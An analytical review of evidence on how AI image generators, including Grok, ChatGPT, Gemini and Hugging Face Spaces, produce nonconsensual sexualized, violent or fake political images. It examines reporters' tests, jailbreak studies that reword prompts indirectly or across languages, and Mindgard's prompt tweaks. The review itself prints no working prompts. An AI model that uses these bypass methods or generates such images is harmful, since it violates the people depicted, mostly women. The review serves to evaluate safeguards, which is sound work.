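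Between January 14 and 16, Reuters reporters gave Grok 55 prompts, and it produced sexualized images in response to 45 of them (82 percent). According to NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, which carries the Reuters report, the reporters had told Grok in 31 of those 45 cases that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28 they tried 43 more prompts, and 29 (67 percent) worked.

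Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The uncertainty is greater still because some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, and a chatbot that has complied with one request may be more likely to comply with the next.

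Grok did not produce the requested image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but only seven of those prompts got a reply that the request was inappropriate. Others got no answer, a generic error, or an image of a different person who seemed to be AI-generated. Counting all 24 as refusals could overstate how well Grok's safeguards worked, because some may have been technical faults.

These reporters didn't bypass the January safeguard either. X had applied its new restriction to Grok's public account on X, but Conger and colleagues found that it did not cover Grok's app or website. A user could therefore avoid the restriction by switching to either one. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that this gap made X's statements about the change misleading.

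The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. This is the best evidence available that the response to a plain request depends more on the company than on the user, since the same people sent the prompts and neither skill nor persistence can explain the difference. The three competitors' refusals, all in the same month, also suggest that such requests were not too hard to recognize.

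The size of the competitors' lead is harder to judge because Reuters does not say how many prompts each one received. Even if each had received all 98, a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. The prompts were also unusually easy to refuse. A user who intends to humiliate a colleague has no reason to say so, and a safeguard would not normally be told that the person objects. The reporters also did not ask any of the systems for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok or its rivals would have handled those requests.

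### Swimwear edits in ChatGPT and Gemini

In early 2026, the Brazilian news site Sampi published a test in which ChatGPT replaced people's clothes with swimwear. The reporter used pictures of himself and of AI-generated characters. At about the same time, ChatGPT declined every edit in a Reuters test that asked for similar changes. The requests differed in several ways, but the obvious difference is that Reuters told ChatGPT the subject did not consent, and Sampi's reporter made no such statement.

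OpenAI told the Brazilian reporter that it had recently loosened systems that were too restrictive and had blocked, for example, pictures of breastfeeding and of adults in swimwear in non-sexual settings. It also said it protects people against the use of their likeness without consent, but did not comment on the examples the reporter had sent.

On that account, OpenAI never intended to block swimwear as such, or at least had deliberately stopped blocking it. People have ordinary reasons to see themselves in a swimsuit, and the reporter who edited his own photograph had plainly consented, so his test images were probably not violations. But the system would presumably have produced the same image from a photograph of a neighbour who had not consented, and that would have been a violation. The test shows that a protection based on consent is missing whenever the user says nothing about consent.

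Brazilian law may be stricter than the company's rule. Clarice Tavares, research director of the Brazilian institute InternetLab, told the reporter that sharing such pictures can count as sharing intimate images even if they show no nudity. In 2020, a Brazilian court convicted a man of distributing photographs of his former girlfriend in swimwear.

In the same test, Grok depicted the male reporter as a woman doing a sensual dance, though he had asked for neither change.

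The published evidence on Gemini comes mainly from users. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, from December 2025, described people on Reddit exchanging advice on how to make such edits with these chatbots. Most of the pictures appeared to have been made without the women's consent. One user posted a photo of a woman and asked for a swimwear version, which another user soon supplied. One thread's title described the process as very easy.

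The Reddit thread is not good evidence about plain requests, however. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) notes that the exchange took place in a community devoted to evading AI safety measures, which Reddit later removed. People do not usually trade advice on wording if the obvious wording works. At least some of these users were rewording requests to bypass a safeguard, and the person who asked another member for the picture did not need a prompt. The thread does not record failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

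### Hugging Face: one request, nine models

Unlike the companies discussed so far, which run their own generators, Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's. Its "Spaces" are free web pages, most of them built by developers, where anyone can try a model without installing it. The site's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether anything enforces that policy.

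On June 25, the researchers collected the most popular Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent showed evidence of a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. There were nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), so roughly 15 had any check. Those 15 or so typically used an explicit-image detector that comes with Stable Diffusion, an older open-weight generator. The review could have missed a filter run by an outside service that a Space relies on, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

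A missing filter would matter less if the models could not generate nudity, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one the same short, plain request to undress a woman in a picture. The woman was AI-generated, to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine complied.

The study tested only nine models, so the share that would comply in a larger group of similar models could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 97 percent. It also used only one prompt, which cannot show how often any of the models would comply with other prompts. Hassan's letter and some news reports say that seven of nine Spaces complied, but the study describes a test of the models that power them. The difference may be small in practice, since almost none of the Spaces the study reviewed had filters. Still, the test mainly measures what the models can and will draw,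 and only the review of the code measures safeguards.

To learn what people ask for, the researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned a generic error, so no picture was made. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A Google model classified 73 percent of them as sexual, and the researchers checked some of the classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent, or about 650, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture. These attempts made up six in ten of all submissions, and 95 percent of the people targeted were women. Another 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, about 50, concerned a minor.

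Most of the people shown were not famous. Recognizable individuals accounted for only 3.6 percent of requests, although the researchers could not tell how many of the others were real rather than AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because some other Spaces advertise themselves as suitable for sexual content and theirs did not. That is reasonable as a comparison with those Spaces, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of people who edit pictures with AI want sexual ones. Users who expect ChatGPT to refuse may go to Hugging Face instead, which would concentrate such requests there. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error message may well have changed a few words and tried again, and each version would have counted separately.

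The experiment measures demand, so it doesn't give a success rate. Together with the other two parts of the study, it shows that people make plain requests in large numbers, that the popular models can usually fulfil them, and that almost no software blocks them, even though a rule exists. Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers adopt safeguards and said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. On August 5, AI Forensics answered part of that argument with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, described in its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Finding the Spaces that need a filter may be more manageable than filtering every request.

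## Can an ordinary rewording get past the filters?

ChatGPT and Gemini declined every plain request in the Reuters tests, but a user who is refused can reword the request and try again. The April 2026 paper by Mustafa and colleagues, a team led from the University of Nottingham, makes the boldest claim about how often this works. They studied how vulnerable current image generators are to prompts that need no code, automated search or access to the model, and concluded that simple rewording reliably gets past the filters, so the risk extends beyond skilled adversaries to everyday users.

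The same team had already made this argument in an earlier paper. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) described five families of rewording for image generators and showed a few pictures obtained with each, but gave success rates only for chatbots that answer in text. Each rate is based on just 15 tasks. One handwritten method succeeded at all 15 on Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 and at none on Claude Sonnet 4. The team described this work as mainly qualitative. They also noted that many image prompts passed the early checks and failed only after the service had generated a picture, so the check on the finished image was evidently stopping some of them. The 2026 paper returns to the same five families and adds numbers.

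### 3,000 attempts on four services

All five families describe the forbidden content indirectly or place it in a setting that seems legitimate, so a check of the wording detects nothing clearly prohibited. The researchers tried each family 150 times on each of Gemini, Grok, Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's Sora, which is better known for making videos. The last column of the table is the mean of the five published rates.

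| Service | Least successful family | Most successful family | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.0% | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| Sora | 49.3% | 74.0% | 61.4% |
| Grok | 54.0% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen | 51.3% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline figure, 74.47 percent, comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022, and not from any of these services. It is the result from Q16, one of three automated checkers. Kharlapenko and colleagues found Q16 unreliable.

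The most successful prompt family worked on Gemini in 107 of 150 attempts, or 71 percent, plus or minus about 7 points at the 95 percent confidence level. That margin assumes the attempts were independent. The researchers say they used various prompts within each family, but not how many, and if a few templates account for most of the attempts, the real uncertainty is larger. The largest gap between two services for the same family is just under ten points. Chance could easily produce a gap that size among so many comparisons, so these results can't be used to rank the four services.

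Four of the 20 published rates are impossible with the 150 attempts described. A rate of 62.33 percent would require 93.5 successes, and 63.00, 73.67 and 59.67 percent would also require half a success. All 20 rates would fit a total of 300, so the researchers may have averaged two reviewers' verdicts or collected two images per attempt. They may also have made simple mistakes. Each discrepancy is only a third of a percentage point, too small to matter by itself, but it means the published description of the test is incomplete or wrong.

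The paper also leaves out details that anyone outside the team would need to repeat the test exactly. Grok appears in the results but not in the list of systems tested. The researchers give no version for Gemini, Sora or Grok, and for Qwen they cite a technical report on a model that reads images and answers in text.

The means for the four services in the 2026 results are also oddly close, within about five points of each other. In the Reuters tests, Grok fulfilled most of the plain requests while Gemini fulfilled none, and the chatbots in the 2025 paper ranged from no successes to a perfect score with the same handwritten method. Rewording might make the rates similar by removing whatever the stricter companies' filters react to, but they would also be similar if all four services allowed many of the pictures anyway.

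### Are these pictures violations?

Some of the study's pictures show nude statues. Google's guidelines for Gemini prohibit pornography, erotic content and sexual body parts shown "in an explicit manner", but Google says it also considers context, including artistic, educational, documentary and scientific uses. 9to5Google reported that Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI allows exceptions on similar grounds. A museum-style nude could well be within those rules.

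When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it also moved from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI's guidelines restrict erotic content and excessive violence but make exceptions for some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). One of the five families produces scenes that imply a threat, which might not count as excessive violence under those guidelines.

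This problem is hard to avoid in any study of rewording. A plain request that succeeds usually produces an obvious violation, but a reworded request is written to seem acceptable, and the more acceptable it seems, the more likely the service is to draw something its policy allows. The pictures therefore tend to be borderline cases, and a small change in the judge's standard changes the success rate a lot.

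Mustafa and colleagues do not name the judge for the four commercial services. They acknowledge that they relied on existing safety checkers and qualitative inspection, which may not match a company's policy or people's judgment. They also do not report how many of the counted pictures were statues or other doubtful cases, so nobody can recalculate the rates without them. If a third of Gemini's 107 successes were permitted images, its rate would fall from 71 percent to 48 percent. If only a quarter were true violations, roughly the precision that Kharlapenko and colleagues measured for some common judges, the rate would fall to 18 percent.

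### Handwritten prompts against automated attacks

The researchers also compared their rewordings with six automated attacks on Stable Diffusion, using its built-in safety checker and two classifiers, Q16 and MHSC. The best handwritten family had an average ASR-4 of 71.5 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for the best automated attack. With a single image per prompt, the averages were 51.6 and 65.8 percent. The handwritten family, which needs no software, did better than three of the six automated attacks.

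However, the two sides of this comparison were probably not tested in the same way. The results for all six automated attacks exactly match those that Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *PLA*, so Mustafa and colleagues presumably copied them instead of running the attacks again. *PLA* used 100 prompts about nudity, whereas Mustafa and colleagues describe their own set as covering both nudity and violence, and they don't give its size. Their text also refers to Stable Diffusion 1.4, although their table is labelled 1.5.

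The comparison also omits the best automated result. Lyu and colleagues tested two versions of their attack, which trains a program to write prompts by scoring the images that come back, but the Nottingham table includes only the weaker one. The stronger version reached 91.5 percent, so the automated attack led the best handwritten family by about 20 points, not 15.

The published averages also contain arithmetic errors. Each should be the mean of a method's results from the three checkers. The averages for the automated attacks are correct, but all of those for the handwritten families are too low. The largest error is an ASR-4 of 35.5 percent that should be 45.5. The best family's ASR-4 barely changes, from 71.5 percent to 71.6. The errors make the researchers' own methods look less effective, so they suggest carelessness rather than exaggeration.

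A more serious problem is that the role of the three checkers is unclear. Both teams define a success as an image that gets past the safety checks and still shows forbidden content, but both also say they used the checkers to measure success. A single checker can't be both filter and judge, since it would have to pass an image and flag it at the same time. If the checkers acted as judges, an ASR-4 of 71.5 percent means they recognized violations for most of the prompts, and a service using the same checkers as filters would have blocked those images. If they acted as filters, somebody else must have decided which of the remaining images were violations, and neither team says who did so for Stable Diffusion.

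On these averages too, extra tries helped less than the independence formula predicts. For an ASR-1 of 51.6 percent, the formula gives an ASR-4 of about 94 percent, but the observed ASR-4 was 71.5 percent. Both observed figures would fit a simple pattern in which 28 percent of prompts never work and the rest work on about 72 percent of tries.

The next table compares the results on Stable Diffusion with those on the four commercial services. Each letter stands for one of the five families, listed from most to least successful. The Stable Diffusion averages are recalculated from the results for the three checkers.

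| Family | Stable Diffusion, ASR-1 | Stable Diffusion, ASR-4 | Mean of the four services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| B | 29.8% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| C | 27.3% | 53.0% | 60.8% |
| D | 26.4% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| E | 16.4% | 45.5% | 51.3% |

Every family did at least as well on commercial services, despite their safeguards, as it did on a four-year-old model with four images per prompt. This is surprising because automated attacks usually work much less well on commercial services. When Lyu and colleagues tried the stronger version of their attack on DALL·E 3, its success rate for nudity fell from 91 to 45 percent, and the weaker version's fell from 87 to 38. Six people judged those images. The test used only 20 prompts, so the stronger version's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent, which is still far below 91.

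Perhaps newer generators follow complicated descriptions better, so a rewording that confused Stable Diffusion now produces the intended picture. Handwritten prompts may also transfer better than automated ones because they don't depend on quirks of one model. Or the researchers may have scored the commercial images more generously than the checkers scored the others. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, but generous scoring is a serious possibility, given how far earlier methods' rates fell when Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored them.

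### From five computer scientists to everyday users

Nobody without a technical background took part in the study. Mustafa and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, drawing on research that describes more than a dozen ways of getting past image filters. Their success rates are therefore more relevant to people who copy a prompt that still works than to those who have to invent one.

The number of attempts is a weaker objection. The researchers made 750 on each service, far more than a casual user would, but they didn't need hundreds to get one picture. If the true success rate is about half, someone with a suitable prompt will usually get a picture within two or three attempts. Persistence would matter much more if the rate were 2 or 3 percent.

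The paper opens with an illustration in which a service blocks a direct request and accepts a reworded one, but its tables give no success rate for direct requests for the same content. Without that rate, we can't tell how much the rewording itself contributed. On Gemini, plain requests might almost always fail, in which case rewording would explain nearly all the successes. On Grok, rewordings worked 54 to 74 percent of the time, while the plain requests in the two Reuters tests worked 82 and 67 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because Reuters asked for edits of photographs, but rewording may have added nothing on Grok.

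A much smaller test of Gemini did include direct requests. In *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025), Kulkarni and Tawade made 24 attempts across eight cases and got 21 images. Two reviewers classified 7 as explicit, 12 as suggestive and 2 as safe. The researchers report that Gemini consistently blocked direct explicit prompts, while less direct approaches, such as escalating over several messages, often succeeded.

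That is the pattern Mustafa and colleagues would predict, but the counts are very small. If no attempt produced more than one image, at most three attempts produced none, so Gemini blocked at most three direct requests. The success rate also depends on the definition of a violation, ranging from 29 percent of attempts if only explicit images count to 79 percent if suggestive ones count too.

### Fake pictures of politicians

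In *PC²*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that did compare plain requests with altered ones. They wrote 240 English prompts, each asking for a realistic picture of one of 36 public figures in a made-up and inflammatory political scene. The scene depended on an object or gesture in 121 prompts and on a written phrase in the other 119. In November 2025, they tried the prompts on ChatGPT's website with three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all passed requests to the same image generator.

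They counted an attempt as successful only if ChatGPT returned an image, the public figure was recognizable, and the political meaning of the original request was intact. Five people labelled the images. In a trial on 20 shared images, their Fleiss' kappa was .84, much higher than Kharlapenko and colleagues' labellers reached on nudity or violence. The five then divided the main set, so only one person judged each image.

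None of the 240 plain requests succeeded with any of the three language models. If the prompts are typical of such requests, their true success rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 percent. The researchers then gave the same requests to a program that rewrites them using several languages. After rewriting, 207 succeeded with GPT-4o (86 percent), 164 with GPT-5 (68 percent) and 183 with GPT-5.1 (76 percent). Because the plain requests had all failed, the researchers could attribute these successes to the rewriting.

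The attack is automated, so its 86 percent success rate is weak evidence of what a casual user could write. The program has almost 1,500 lines of code and chooses among languages according to calculated scores. When the researchers made it choose at random instead, the success rate fell to between 25 and 32 percent. Sometimes ChatGPT asked which of several interpretations the user wanted, and the researchers sent a follow-up message to get the picture.

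Three older methods that Choi and colleagues tested for comparison are closer to ordinary rewording. They are automated, but they mostly replace sensitive terms with milder ones, as a person might. On the 121 prompts about objects and gestures, they succeeded 0, 6 and 10 times with GPT-4o, or at most 8.3 percent of the time. Sometimes ChatGPT accepted the milder wording but drew an anonymous person or a harmless object, which the researchers rightly counted as a failure.

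The gap between 8 percent here and 71 percent in the Nottingham study is too large for differences in scoring alone to explain. Rewording may work better for some kinds of forbidden content than for others. A fake picture of a politician is useless unless viewers recognize the politician, so the reworded prompt has to keep the details that a filter looks for, whereas a nude picture doesn't have to show anyone in particular. A single success rate for "jailbreaks" would hide any such difference.

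Choi and colleagues also tried their prompts on Google's Nano Banana Pro, which produced images for 184 of the 240 plain requests (77 percent). The program raised that only to 205 (85 percent). These figures count the requests that produced images, and the researchers did not establish that the images broke Google's rules. Still, a user who wanted such a picture had little reason to reword a request to Nano Banana Pro, whereas the same plain requests never worked in ChatGPT.

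A casual user could in principle copy one of the program's prompts into ChatGPT, since all the ChatGPT tests ran on the ordinary website. But the team has published only its code and shares the prompts only with verified researchers, and OpenAI has retired the image generator they tested.

### What survives the criticism

It is reasonably safe to conclude that some prompts in everyday language, without any code, have produced forbidden pictures on major services. Mustafa and colleagues counted 440 successes in 750 attempts on Gemini. Even if their judge was lenient, it is hard to believe that all 440 were miscounted. Kulkarni and Tawade reported explicit images from the same company's service, though only seven. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Mindgard got past ChatGPT's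 filters with small changes to a widely shared prompt, and did so again after OpenAI's fix.

The Nottingham team's explanation for this is less certain. They blame filters that react to explicit words and miss the user's intent, but as outsiders they could not see which check had failed. Their explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of its April 2026 safeguards, which include a model trained to reason about content policies and used to examine both the request and the finished image. Such a model can still misjudge a request or an image, but a longer list of forbidden words would not correct those mistakes.

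The rate is the least certain part. The 71 percent for Gemini is how often specialists got a picture they considered a violation when they used their most effective type of rewording on the service as it stood in April 2026 or earlier. An untrained person could do about as well when copying a good prompt but would probably do worse when inventing one, and only a test with untrained people can show how much worse.

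## What happens when untrained people try, or when nobody is trying?

Reporters ran the best tests of plain requests, and Mustafa and colleagues wrote their rewordings themselves, so neither kind of evidence shows what an untrained person would manage alone. The main public experiment with volunteers is an older contest called Adversarial Nibbler, in which members of the public tried to get harmful pictures out of image generators using prompts that had to look harmless. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the first round, which ran from July 1 to October 10, 2023. Because the prompts had to look harmless, the contest also offers some evidence about unrequested violations.

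### Seven prompts each

Volunteers typed a prompt into a web page and got back up to 12 pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The pictures appeared in random order, with no sign of which model had made each one. A volunteer who saw a harmful picture could submit it after answering four questions about the prompt and the harm. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14, then judged each submission. Volunteers earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

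Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. The median volunteer tried seven prompts, which is one of the few published indications of how persistent people are, but only a rough guide to users of a chat app. The contest gave volunteers a reason to continue, since more submissions could earn more points, but someone determined to humiliate a particular person might try much harder.

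The mean was 57 prompts per participant, far above the median, because one participant tried about 7,161, nearly 60 percent of all attempts. Without that participant, the mean would be about 24. Such persistence makes this participant a skilled adversary rather than a casual user. The same person made more than a third of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues say they used random samples of this person's entries to keep them from skewing the analysis, but their published counts of harms and prompts add up to roughly the full set of submissions. Those counts presumably include all of the entries, so they partly reflect one person's habits.

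The other volunteers were not typical of the public either. The organizers aimed their publicity at academics, advertised on X and on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and held six hackathons at colleges including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. The rewards were a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a research workshop. Participants were anonymous, and the organizers collected no information about their skills. Most probably knew more about AI than a typical user, although the task required no code.

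### Why 88 out of 214 is not a success rate

Of the 214 people, 88 (41 percent) submitted a picture, but the true success rate among untrained people could be higher or lower. Some of the other 126 may have seen harmful pictures and not bothered with the questions, while others may have tried one prompt out of curiosity and left. The raters also considered about three in ten submitted pictures safe, so some of the 88 may have had no real success.

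The number of pictures also made success easier than in an ordinary app. If each picture independently had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a prompt that returned 12 pictures would produce at least one harmful picture 11 percent of the time. Seven such prompts would together produce at least one 57 percent of the time. The real figures would be lower because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, but even a fairly safe set of models could produce harmful pictures for many volunteers to submit.

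The task was harder than a real user's because the prompt had to look innocent, but easier because any kind of harmful picture counted. A real user may want a specific picture, such as a fake nude of a classmate.

Counting prompts instead of people doesn't give a reliable success rate either. Volunteers tried about 12,100 different prompts and submitted pictures from about 1,240, or one in ten, but they chose which results to submit and nobody checked the rest by hand. The team also decided not to publish results for each model, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses, so the contest provides no rate for DALL·E 2 alone and can't be used to compare OpenAI's safeguards with those around Stable Diffusion.

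The contest continued for three more rounds, bringing its total to 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were unique. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) returned to this data but focused mainly on automation rather than volunteers. It still used DALL·E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion so that the new results could be compared with the old ones. Four language models produced about 27,650 variations from 1,000 of the volunteers' prompts. This took about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months.

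No published study appears to measure how many untrained people can get a violating image from a current commercial generator. Such a study could be small. If 200 people recruited from the general public each had ten tries in an ordinary app and 40 succeeded, the success rate per person would be 20 percent, plus or minus about 5.5 points. The researchers could then give half the group a prompt found online to measure how much copying helps.

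The obstacles to such studies are mostly ethical, because they ask people to create pictures that may upset them, on services whose rules forbid it. Quaye and colleagues gave volunteers advice on protecting themselves, and had professional raters check the pictures because they thought it unethical to make participants check each other's. Researchers could partly avoid these problems by testing a rule whose violation upsets nobody, such as a ban on protected cartoon characters. But the results might not apply to nudity or violence, which companies may guard against more carefully.

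### What the raters saw and the filters missed

The submissions can't provide a success rate, but Quaye and colleagues used them to compare human raters' judgments with those of proprietary safety classifiers. They ran every submission through five classifiers for text and seven for images. In 32.8 percent of submissions, the raters judged the prompt unsafe but the text classifiers passed it.

The table gives the team's more detailed counts, which differ slightly from that percentage.

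| Raters' verdict on the prompt | Text classifiers' verdict | Submissions | Pictures the raters judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 504 | 86.7% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 227 | 73.1% |
| Safe | Safe | 657 | 64.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 132 | 37.1% |

The text classifiers flagged only 31 percent of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe. Prompts that only the raters considered unsafe produced an unsafe picture 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for prompts that only the classifiers flagged. Quaye and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to recognize the intent behind an indirect description, which the classifiers lack.

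That is plausible, but the raters had the advantage of seeing each prompt with its picture, and a violent picture can make an ambiguous sentence look sinister in hindsight. They were also less reliable on prompts than on pictures. On test items with known answers, they judged 82 percent of prompts and 92 percent of pictures correctly.

The 31 percent figure doesn't show how many bad prompts a commercial filter would catch, because volunteers earned points for prompts that looked safe, and the collection therefore contains few of the openly prohibited requests that a filter blocks most easily. The researchers also applied these classifiers afterwards, so the classifiers may not have been the filters protecting the five models. OpenAI's own prompt check for Images 2.0 did much better, though with different prompts and a much newer system.

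The image classifiers, which checked the generated pictures, did far better than the text classifiers on the contest's submissions. They detected 86 percent of the pictures that the raters judged unsafe, about the same share as OpenAI's image check detected in standard mode.

People disagreed with each other as well as with the software. Volunteers labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters saw that harm in only three. The gap between volunteers and raters was much smaller for sexual images (821 versus 769) and moderate for violent ones (322 versus 214). Quaye and colleagues attribute the disagreement about stereotypes to people's backgrounds and experiences, and note that their raters were probably less diverse than the volunteers. A stereotyped picture can be harmful without breaking a service's rules, so many of the 407 might not count as violating images.

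Quaye and colleagues' follow-up found similar disagreement among three automated classifiers, which checked the pictures that volunteers had submitted with the 1,000 selected prompts. NudeNet flagged 41 percent, Q16 18 percent, and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter 15 percent, although a volunteer had considered each picture harmful. The researchers had chosen only a quarter of the prompts for sexual content, so NudeNet's 41 percent probably includes false alarms, unless many pictures in the other categories also contained nudity.

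### How innocent were the prompts?

Volunteers marked 754 of their submissions (50.1 percent) as using "no concrete attack", which the questionnaire explained as meaning that it was unclear why the failure had happened. A volunteer who kept trying prompts until one produced a harmful picture could truthfully choose this option, so the figure is not strong evidence that ordinary prompts often produce harmful pictures by accident.

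The raters were also more suspicious than the volunteers. Only 342 submissions contained no concrete attack according to at least three of the five raters. A majority saw coded language or symbols in 336, more than twice the 147 that volunteers had labelled that way.

The contest's goal was to get an unsafe picture from a safe prompt. Raters judged that about 470 submissions, or 31 percent, met this stricter standard. These are the contest's best examples of unrequested violations, because most of the raters saw nothing wrong with the prompt. But their writers were looking for failures, and they discarded thousands of prompts that produced nothing worth submitting. The examples therefore show that harmless wording can produce a harmful picture, but not how often this happens to someone who wants a harmless one.

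### Pictures nobody asked for

OpenAI has known about this problem for years. According to Quaye and colleagues, the company acknowledged that its early testing of DALL·E 2 covered such cases only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes a test that measured how many harmless but potentially leading prompts produced "racy" pictures.

*ART* (2024) describes an automated search for safe-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures, meant to protect users with no bad intentions. In each of 50 rounds, one language model writes a prompt for a chosen category of harm, and a second model examines the resulting picture and suggests changes. On three unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion, 56 to 63 percent of the prompts passed a set of text checks and then produced at least one flagged picture out of five.

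These figures are weak evidence of how often users produce harmful images by accident. The program starts with a harmful category and revises its wording to get closer to that category, which a user with no bad intentions would never do. For comparison, the researchers tested 255 captions from a public collection of photographs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of the 248 that passed the text checks, 16 (6.45 percent) produced a flagged picture. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 10 percent.

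Even 6.45 percent probably far overstates the accident rate. Each caption was used to generate five pictures, and it was counted as a failure if any of six image detectors flagged any one of them. The detectors raised only 24 flags on 1,240 pictures, so fewer than 2 percent of the pictures were flagged. Half of the flags came from the unreliable Q16, and the researchers attribute these results mainly to oversensitive detectors. However, photograph captions are blander than many things people ask for. Someone illustrating a war novel or an anatomy lesson is presumably more likely to get an unwanted picture than someone who wants a dog on a beach.

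The choice of judge can change the result even more for newer models. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran the ART program on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and got a success rate of 45 percent with one automated judge and 1.6 percent with another. Without human labels for those pictures, neither number reliably measures how often the model fails.

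The volunteers' prompts from Adversarial Nibbler also produced flagged pictures on a model they had not been written for. *ART* tested a random 255 of them on FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight generator, with no filter checking the pictures. Of the 197 prompts that passed the text checks, 121 (61.4 percent) produced at least one flagged picture among five. That is far above the figure for photograph captions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so oversensitive detectors alone are unlikely to explain it. *ART* also reports some harmful pictures from two commercial services, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, made with safe-looking prompts, but gives no success rate for either.

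Part of the cause is the training images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained versions of a generator on datasets with different shares of images that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. When 9.6 percent of the training images were flagged, about 25 percent of the generated images were unsafe. When every flagged image was removed, about 16 percent were still unsafe. These rates depend on the test prompts, so the difference between them is more informative than either one.

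Removing flagged images helped but left much of the problem, possibly because the classifier had missed some unsafe images. A second classifier flagged about an eighth of the images that the first had passed, although some of those flags may have been false alarms. A generator may also be able to combine elements that were acceptable separately into a forbidden picture. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model is unable to draw something just because its training data passed a filter.

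### The Mindgard findings

The most publicized recent example is a widely shared ChatGPT prompt that Mindgard altered in early May 2026. The original produced unsettling pictures, but according to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to get graphic sexual and violent images, even though the prompt didn't mention such content.

Mindgard says ChatGPT chose the subjects "of its own volition". That is true in the sense that nobody requested a particular scene, but Mindgard's researchers worded the prompt to get unrestricted output and knew what they were trying to provoke. The result falls somewhere between a reworded request and an unrequested violation.

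The original prompt was already circulating, so any casual user could paste it into ChatGPT. Mindgard says that people who did so got creepy pictures, and that the worst material appeared only after the firm changed the wording. A curious user could have made the same kind of change without technical knowledge, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

Mindgard says a minor variation of the prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix. The firm suspects that OpenAI added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such pictures. This would explain why a small change was enough, but Mindgard could not see OpenAI's safeguards, and a more elaborate check could also have missed the new version. The tests predate Images 2.5, so they don't show whether the prompt works now.

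On June 11, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported the problem to xAI, Grok's maker, the next day and received an automated reply. Mindgard published its findings on July 14, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

When Axios also tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused to generate an image. Mindgard, which had given Axios a video of the prompt working the previous weekend, said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be accurate. If the prompt worked one time in ten, five attempts would all fail 59 percent of the time. But Axios doesn't say how many times it tried, and Grok may instead have refused because its safeguard had improved since the video.

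It is also less clear with Grok that the pictures broke the service's rules. According to Axios, Grok's terms of service warn users that responses may involve sexual situations or violence if they choose certain features or use suggestive language. That warning doesn't necessarily permit such content, and Mindgard's prompt reportedly didn't ask for it, but some of the pictures may still have been allowed. Mindgard describes Grok's images as more stylized and less realistic than ChatGPT's.

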